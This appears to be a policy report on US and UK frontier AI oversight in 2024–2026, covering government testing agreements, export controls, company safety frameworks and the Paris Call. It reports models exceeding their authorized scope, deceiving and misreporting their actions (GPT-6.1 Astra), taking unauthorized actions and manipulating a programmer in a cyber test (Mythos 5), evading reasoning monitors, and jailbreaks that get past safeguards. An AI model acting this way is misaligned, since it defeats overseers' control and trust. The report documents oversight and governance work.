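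Opinions on the Defense Production Act do not divide neatly by party. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, criticized both parties for turning a wartime law into a general tool of economic intervention. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, treated the act as an important potential tool for governing AI but suggested saving its most extraordinary powers for emergencies. Trump said in September 2026 that the act and other existing laws already let the government rein in AI threats, according to Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*.

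### The revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation is in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to a note to the federal code reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. It is the 59th item in a list of 78 revoked orders and memoranda.

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179. In its fifth section (Federal Register, 2025), he directed his advisers to immediately review all policies, regulations and other actions taken under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy of promoting American dominance in AI.

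The instruction to the Commerce Department to require reports ended immediately, and the proposed rule no longer had an order to carry out. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued new versions of its guidance on how federal agencies use and buy AI. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, remained in place.

Work that agencies had already finished also remained after the order ended. By January 2024, for example, nine agencies had completed assessments of the risks of AI in critical infrastructure such as the electric grid. The government still had the companies' answers to the survey. Section 705 and Obama's delegation of it also remained in effect, so Commerce could have sent AI developers another survey without a new order from the president.

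The order was in effect for 448 days, just under 15 months. The duty to report lasted 360 days, counting from the January 2024 survey. Even that figure may be too high, because the bureau had issued only one survey, and the quarterly duty in the proposed rule never took effect.

### Whether a finished rule would have lasted longer

A final rule would have remained in place after Biden's order was revoked on January 20. The proposal also cited the Defense Production Act and Obama's delegation, so two of its three legal sources would still have stood. The new administration would normally have needed another rulemaking to repeal the rule.

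Congress could have acted faster. The Congressional Review Act lets it cancel a recent regulation with simple majority votes and the president's signature, and a new Congress can also cancel rules issued in the last months of the old one. Any final version of a rule proposed in September 2024 would have fallen within that period, and Trump's party controlled both houses. Agencies cannot reissue a canceled rule in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a law allowing it, so finishing the rule late could have made a similar one harder to issue later.

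Even if the rule had survived, it might have produced little information. Companies had to disclose their test results only in answer to questions from the bureau, whose officials now worked for Trump. Those officials could have asked a few harmless questions, or declined to pursue companies that stopped filing.

The act also expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* explains that a few of its powers are permanent, such as the government's review of foreign takeovers, but the rest end when the act expires. Section 705 is not permanent. The act lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, so even a rule that had survived until then would have lost its legal basis for several weeks.

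Congress then renewed the act for short periods. In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) gave the next expiry date as September 30, and by mid-September Phillips reported that the act would expire in December. In April a House committee had voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the act to 2031 and allow the Title I power to compel companies to be used only during declared emergencies and disasters. Without such an extension, a reporting rule would still have depended on Congress renewing the act every few months.

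## Government testing agreements with several AI companies

The government's testing agreements with AI companies were voluntary, so they did not depend on the Defense Production Act. They outlasted the executive order that had required companies to report.

In November 2023 the Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, a standards agency that does not regulate companies. On August 29, 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the institute's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to the company's major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Fiona Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*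 (2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying at the time that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards." The institute had never had the power to limit anyone, and it continued its testing after the change.

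On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that CAISI's arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under "updated MOUs." Neither announcement included Meta, which also develops large models.

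By October 2026 CAISI had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### How an evaluation runs

An evaluation starts when a developer gives CAISI access to a model, often before the public can use it. Developers frequently provide a version with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can measure the model's skills directly. If an ordinary version refuses to plan a cyberattack, testers can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or a safeguard blocked the answer. They can then test the safeguards separately by trying to get the ordinary version to do things it should refuse.

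Two Anthropic models from June 2026 show why both kinds of test are useful. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners working on cyberdefense. Tests of Mythos 5 indicate what an attacker would gain by getting past all of Fable 5's safeguards, and tests of Fable 5 indicate how hard that would be.

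A successful jailbreak may not give an attacker anything dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, and deliberately sets them to block many harmless requests too. Someone may therefore get past a classifier and receive only routine help with fixing software. Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Governments had no agreed standard for deciding when a jailbreak was serious enough to act on.

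CAISI focuses on abilities that matter to national security, and its agreements allow testing in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts that CAISI convenes. Companies sometimes send their own technical experts. OpenAI's, for example, stayed in Washington during the tests of GPT-5.6 to answer questions.

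The company and participating officials can learn the test results without the public seeing them. NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements," which leaves the company to decide what to do about a bad result.

The two announcements describe the access in general terms but leave out most of the details that would show how firmly a company has committed itself.

| Subject | What the announcements disclose | What they leave out |
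|---|---|---|
| Access before release | CAISI can evaluate models before the public gets them | How many days it has, and which models a company must provide |
| Safeguards | Developers frequently reduce or remove them for testing | Whether a company may refuse to do so |
| Setting | Tests may take place in classified environments | How CAISI protects the models it receives |
| Results | The government can suggest improvements | Whether the company must reply, and who decides on publication |
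| A dangerous finding | Improvements are voluntary | Whether the company has promised any delay |
| Ending the agreement | Nothing | How much notice either side must give |

In June 2026, Anthropic made its commitments under the arrangement more specific. It promised to give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to assign technical staff to work alongside government evaluators, tell officials about significant jailbreaks, and provide computing power for government tests. It did not set a minimum testing period or promise to delay a release if the evaluators objected.

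### What the published evaluations measured

The American and British institutes ran their first joint pre-deployment tests in late 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, and published the results in November and December. Both evaluations covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. The Claude evaluation also examined safeguards.

The American team tested o1 on 40 publicly available cybersecurity challenges. The model solved 18 of them (45 percent), compared with 14 (35 percent) for the best of the earlier models in the comparison. It solved three cryptography problems that none of the other models had solved. This was evidence of improvement on contained puzzles, but it did not show that o1 could break into a defended network.

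In the Claude evaluation, the American testers found that publicly known techniques usually got past the built-in safeguards they tested, and noted that other AI systems had similar weaknesses. The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. Both companies had already released their models when the reports came out, so outsiders could not use the results to argue for or against release. Neither report described a launch delayed because of the tests.

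CAISI has also tested models without an agreement. In September 2025, it published an evaluation comparing models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. When testers used a common jailbreaking method, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, while the American reference models complied with 8 percent. CAISI did not need permission to test DeepSeek's models, which anyone could download, and DeepSeek had no duty to respond.

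In May 2026, the British institute published results from testing a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model can attempt an attack. In *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, Shah (2026) reported that the model completed one range in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten. No model had completed the second range before. Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes are consistent with a true rate from about 7 to 65 percent, but even one shows that the model can sometimes complete the attack.

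CAISI's work on the newest American models is harder to judge because the administration stopped it from publishing reports in June 2026. The public has since learned about its tests of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 mainly from the companies, officials and journalists. In October 2026 the company Scale published a chemistry benchmark, DualChem, through a partnership with the center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described it as a tool to help government agencies determine the chemistry risks of AI models. A benchmark shows how officials might measure a danger, but readers need the scores to know how a particular model performed.

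### Fable 5: tested, released and then withdrawn

Fable 5 went through government testing before Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the British institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own teams had together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. It says none of them had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

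On June 12, Anthropic received a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

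The directive relied on export-control powers, not the testing agreement. These powers gave the government legal force that CAISI lacked. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known use of export-control powers of this kind. Anthropic said it disagreed with the decision but was complying with a legal directive.

The government's pre-release tests do not appear to have led to the directive either. By Anthropic's account, the government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the exploit demonstration on eight less capable models, all of which could do it, and concluded that the bypass had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion,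 though other researchers could check it against models that were still available.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that CAISI seemed to have tested Fable 5 in the days before the shutdown, but that its work apparently had little influence on the decision. Presidential advisers, business leaders and cabinet officials were competing to shape the response. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities and later held technical meetings with Anthropic.

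Testing probably had more influence on how the episode ended. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also refused more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards, and according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong." CAISI could not publish its own report, so the public got this favorable finding from Anthropic, the company whose product had been tested.

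The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick said in a statement quoted by GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve" the model. Anthropic changed its safeguards during the government's review. But the company was trying to end a legally binding shutdown, so the change is weak evidence of what it would have done after receiving the same advice under the testing agreement alone.

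### GPT-5.6: a delay without a formal order

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the clearest public case of a company delaying a frontier model's general release at the government's request. OpenAI showed officials the model and its launch plans in advance. Two White House offices then asked for a staggered release, according to a report by The Information that Tom's Hardware summarized. On June 26, 2026, OpenAI opened a limited preview. Quartz (2026) reported that the preview would start with 20 partners and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer."

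OpenAI cooperated but said such a process should not become "the long-term default," Cybersecurity Dive reported. The company argued that the delay kept useful tools from customers, including people defending computer networks.

CAISI ran more tests while access was limited. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that these tests and meetings between OpenAI and officials came before the administration's "green light" for a wider launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. In Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration and called the government's technical abilities "impressive."

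Altman's account suggests that the government review had some practical effect. But he did not link any particular change to a test result, and the request to limit the release came before the additional tests. When the preview began, he already hoped to release the model publicly a couple of weeks later, which is roughly what happened. The tests may have improved GPT-5.6 without adding to the delay.

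It is also unclear how freely OpenAI agreed. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its limited release as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's shutdown. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies make their own release decisions. The official cited the June 2026 order, which bars mandatory licensing.

However, Tom's Hardware also carried a report that Lutnick had called Altman and warned him not to release the model publicly without approval from government agencies. Two weeks earlier, Lutnick's department had effectively forced Anthropic's best models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to take such a warning seriously, whatever its testing agreement allowed. But fear of the same treatment can't explain all of OpenAI's cooperation. According to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model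 release* (2026), the company had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models.

### The British institute and a model it did not receive

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests frontier models by agreement and has no direct regulatory powers. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says AISI is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wants to develop technical standards with industry.

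The British institute has a much larger budget than CAISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put CAISI's annual allocation at $10 million, about one-eighth of the British figure. Transformer put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including part of a government technology loan, and reported that the British institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

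Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 each listed several weaknesses discovered by the British institute and none discovered by CAISI. The British testers may have found more, but CAISI's findings could also be classified or confidential. The comparison therefore shows only that the British institute had more visible influence.

More money and staff did not give the British institute a right to test every model. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on September 1, 2026, without first giving it to the institute. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relayed the Financial Times' report that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* added that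 similar organizations in the United States got access, and that the decision had raised fears of protectionism.

Anthropic did not explain its decision. It may have been wary of sharing the model abroad after the June export controls, which had covered foreign nationals. It may also have had security concerns, because the British institute was dealing with a serious testing incident at the time. In late July, the institute had run 122 attempts with seven models on two cyber ranges. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported 19 unauthorized actions in ten of those attempts. In one case, a version of Mythos 5 without safety filters tried to manipulate a real programmer.

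The institute had given the models internet access to imitate the tools an attacker would have. Working with models that lack safeguards makes the testers' own laboratory more dangerous, and after the incident the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, said the institute could resume most of its work after tightening internet controls, adding live monitoring and reconsidering the design of its tests.

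Whatever Anthropic's reason, it launched Mythos 5.1 anyway, and no penalty became public. Outsiders would struggle to spot a similar case in the United States. CAISI reported completing more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but that total does not show which releases CAISI missed or how long it had for each test.

### What survived the change of president

The January 2025 revocation did not cancel the memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. The new administration kept the institute open and retained its testing staff, but put more emphasis on national security and competition with China.

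Testing foreign models helped CAISI win support from Republicans. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, praised CAISI's public comparisons of Chinese and American systems. Voluntary testing also fit the administration's opposition to AI regulation, because officials could learn about new models without requiring licenses.

In spring 2026 the government had a more urgent reason to keep testing. Anthropic's Mythos could find software flaws quickly enough to alarm officials, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched its abilities. Company sources told Axios, in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, that the leading developers were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps." The developers also wanted to get defensive tools to network defenders faster. A testing agreement can last a long time when both sides find it useful, even if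 either could leave.

But the testing body became somewhat less independent and spoke publicly far less. In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned a few months later. By November NIST's head was also serving as the center's acting director. Former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office.

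Critics of this change worry that political officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, because the center could gain influence inside the government while telling the public less.

The administration had already reduced the information available to the public. Transformer reported that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the Google, Microsoft and xAI agreements. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. On June 30, Senator Budd's office (2026) released his letter urging the White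 House to let CAISI publish its research where possible. As of early November, CAISI had not resumed publication.

Some findings should stay secret, especially instructions for bypassing a safeguard that a company has not yet fixed. But CAISI's earlier reports gave overall scores and described weaknesses in general terms. Without similar reports, outsiders can't tell whether a company fixed a problem, whether officials exaggerated one, or whether the evaluators had enough time.

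Congress could write CAISI's role into law. Transformer reported in July 2026 that one bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would do this and raise CAISI's funding to $20 million. A separate draft would authorize $100 million and require frontier developers to have a licensed auditor, though they would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The first bill would make CAISI harder for a hostile administration to abolish, but CAISI would largely keep doing its current work, which depends on companies agreeing to hand over their models.

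## Company safety frameworks after the 2024 Seoul summit

Under a testing agreement, the company decides what to do about a bad result. A safety framework is the company's published policy for making that decision. It lists the dangerous abilities the company will test for and the safeguards it must have before releasing or continuing to train a model with those abilities. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December.

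In May 2024, at a summit hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom, sixteen companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks. Four more companies made the same promise later.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below them, and publish the result before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. If no safeguard could keep the risk below a threshold, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all."

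The Seoul commitments went further than the White House commitments, which did not link test results to decisions about release. But each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody else had the power to decide whether it had crossed one.

There was already reason to doubt such promises. Four developers had agreed at the previous summit in Bletchley Park, England, to let the British institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a Politico report that three of the four had not yet done so. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who had written a report for the summit, welcomed the new commitments but told Tech Monitor (2024) that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures."

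METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve of the twenty signers as having published a framework by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Nearly all of them met the Paris deadline, several with only days to spare. xAI had only a draft by then and published its final version in August 2025. The other eight signers, including Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu, were not on METR's list.

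The Seoul commitment required little new work from OpenAI, which had published its framework five months earlier and pointed to it in its progress update before the Paris summit (OpenAI, 2025). The commitment probably had more effect on companies such as Meta and Amazon, which had no such document in May 2024.

### From a test to a release: OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also reaches this threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

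OpenAI staff first run automated tests and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can ask for deeper study, such as tests by human experts, before it decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff write a second report on the safeguards, and the group recommends whether to release the model. The chief executive, or someone he names, makes the final decision, which the board of directors can reverse.

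OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen those flaws during training, so the company built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

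The framework then required safeguards against criminals using the model and against the model attacking something on its own. To address the first danger, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. Other safeguards were meant to catch the requests Astra did not refuse.

The company placed tempting targets around very hard tasks to test whether the model would attack them instead of doing its work. Sol tried to reach them in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. The company also added monitoring that can stop a task when the model appears to exceed its permissions.

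OpenAI judged that these safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and released Astra on September 3. Under the framework, staff are supposed to set a measure of success for each safeguard, but the September 1 post did not include a minimum acceptable refusal rate. Outsiders could see that Astra had improved on Sol but could not tell how close it had come to failing.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, also disclosed a weakness in the monitoring. Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI said it found this mainly in tests that pushed the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

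It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its rule for developing Critical models. Under the framework, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks, mainly because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. Astra was not involved in the break-in.

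On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reported that the company's largest planned training run was on hold while smaller-scale training and testing continued. On September 1, OpenAI wrote that it had restarted the large run on August 28. The same post announced that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were good enough, so OpenAI never officially had a Critical model without adequate safeguards. The framework also calls for extra safeguards on models "forecasted to reach" the threshold, and on a strict reading the duty to halt might have begun on August 7.

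The framework clearly had some practical effect. OpenAI delayed its best model and introduced monitoring that it estimated added roughly 20 percent to the cost of running the monitored systems. But the incident may have influenced these measures as much as the written rule did. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody had been monitoring the model responsible because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated it.

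### How OpenAI changed its rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which was in force at the time of the Seoul summit, rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after safeguards. OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025, before applying it to Astra.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Only if risk after safeguards is "medium" or below | Allowed at High or Critical if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Vaguer |
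| Critical cyber ability | Exploits "across all software projects" | Exploits in "many" hardened critical systems | Tighter, because a model reaches it sooner |
| Persuasion | One of four tracked risks | Outside the framework | Looser |
| Timing of tests | During training too, including after each doubling of effective computing power | Before each covered release, and earlier if forecasts justify it | Looser |
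| Emergency drills | At least once a year | "Deprioritize safety drills" | Looser |
| Weaker safeguards at a competitor | No exception | OpenAI may lower its own, on conditions | Conditional |

OpenAI gave reasons for most of these changes. It was releasing models more often and wanted automated tests that could keep up. It said the "low" and "medium" labels had played no part in how staff applied the framework. It dropped persuasion because the new version covered only risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and because it thought persuasion called for society-wide responses.

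Fortune (2025) highlighted the removal of the "medium" limit and found safety experts divided, with some praising the clearer categories. The release rule changed less than it appears to have, because the old limit applied to risk after safeguards, so OpenAI could already have released a very capable model if it thought its safeguards worked. But the old version did set a maximum level for the remaining risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an AI safety forum, called the new structure more sensible but said it "isn't much of a commitment," because it did not specify how sure the company had to be that its safeguards would work.

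OpenAI's clause on competitors applies if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then relax its own requirements, but only if it says publicly that it is doing so, the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it stays more protective than the other developer. The last condition requires little if the competitor has almost no safeguards. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any use of the clause.

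The 2023 version also gave a Preparedness team specific duties, including a monthly report to the company's leaders and board. The 2025 version does not mention the team, so the framework no longer requires OpenAI to have one. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July (recounted in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained.

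OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any model became Critical. On August 18, 2026, it said it would revise the framework, but it does not appear to have published a new version before releasing Astra 16 days later. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring a structured written argument about safety before any large reinforcement learning run (training by trial, error and reward) continues. The company was still working on a framework to make this a rule. In November, it began letting outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its models and safeguards on site, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

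California and the European Union now require large developers to have safety frameworks, and OpenAI wrote a separate one for those laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. Practices that go beyond the law remain in OpenAI's older framework, which the company can still change at its discretion.

### Anthropic and the promise to pause

Anthropic's first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with its own security measures and safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the next level's protections in place before a model needed them.

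The promise survived several revisions. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. But it also relaxed the third level's security requirement by narrowing the kinds of insiders that security had to stop. Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that level.

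Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced the general promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix, "Commitments Related to Competitors," sets out when Anthropic would hold back. Broadly, the company would delay a dangerous model if it believed it was well ahead of its competitors, but it no longer promises to stop if others are close behind with weaker safeguards.

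Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Anthropic (2026) also said the policy had shortcomings, because tests had often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold and a single company could not easily achieve the strongest security levels.

The argument about competitors is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. A promise to pause is most useful when a developer has the most to lose by stopping, which is when competitors are close. Anthropic removed the promise in roughly those conditions. The new version also relies on Anthropic's own judgment of its lead, which outsiders can't easily check.

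Other parts of the policy became stricter. Anthropic must now publish a safety roadmap and regular Risk Reports, and the policy has rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. Readers may learn more about a model's dangers than they did under the old policy, even though Anthropic has promised less about what it will do in response. By July 8, Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to version 3.4, which still had the appendix on competitors.

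### A model that OpenAI did not release

On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation the same day, one day before AI company leaders signed the 2026 accord. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back.

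Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorized scope and the other of whether it reported its actions accurately.

It is not publicly clear who made the decision or which rule they applied. Under the 2025 framework, the decision belonged to chief executive Sam Altman or someone he had named, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. Deception is not one of the framework's three tracked abilities, so deception alone does not put a model over a threshold. But if GPT-6.1 was as good at hacking as GPT-6, it would have needed safeguards against the model acting on its own. One way to meet that requirement is to show "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception. Jain's explanation fits this clause, though it would also fit a separate, unpublished OpenAI standard.

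No law or official is known to have required OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, so the cancellation is good evidence that a company's own standard can stop a launch. OpenAI also gave up something of value, because the model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

But holding the model back was a limited sacrifice for OpenAI. It had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It also had a commercial reason to do so, because customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. A harder test would be holding back a model that customers loved and that was dangerous mainly to other people.

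The Seoul promise may soon be tested. On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would avoid a release decision, but the Seoul promise also covers development, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

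### How outsiders graded the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a paper by researchers at the French nonprofit SaferAI, graded all twelve frameworks on METR's list. It used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical fields, grouped under four headings: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governance. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent. Hardly any company had given a number for the risk it would accept, or said clearly which model capabilities would make it pause development.

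The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, published its *AI Safety Index* in December 2025. A panel of experts reviewed evidence on 35 indicators for eight companies and assigned letter grades. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+. This index covers what companies do, including their research and information sharing, as well as what they write, so a good framework has a limited effect on a company's grade.

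SaferAI's criteria make it easy to see why a company lost points, but a company could gain points by writing a better document and then ignoring it. Expert grades can take conduct into account, but they depend more on who is on the panel. Both sets of grades came out before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and before OpenAI first had to apply its Critical threshold.

### The Paris Call

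On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (TNW, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). The signers promised to have models tested by outsiders "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents.

The alerts are the more useful addition to the Seoul commitments, which mainly concern what a company does with its own models. An incident such as the Hugging Face break-in harms an outside company and may reveal a weakness that other developers share. A quick warning could help them fix it, but the Call sets no deadline for sending one.

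In other respects, signatories of the Paris Call commit to less than the Seoul signatories did. The Call has no common risk limits, and each company can decide when outside testing is appropriate. Google and Meta, which had signed in Seoul, did not sign the Paris Call. Neither did the United States or China, where nearly all of the leading developers are based.

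## The June 2026 executive order and its unpublished testing framework

By the time of the Paris Call, the United States had its own voluntary testing scheme. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed his officials to create the scheme. They finished the rules two months later and showed them to a group of AI companies, but did not publish them.

### From the Mythos alarm to a canceled signing

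The Trump administration had mostly opposed new AI safety rules until spring 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The model could exploit flaws in major operating systems without human help. Anthropic shared it with about 50 organizations so they could patch their software. When the company proposed adding another 70, the White House objected, partly on national security grounds.

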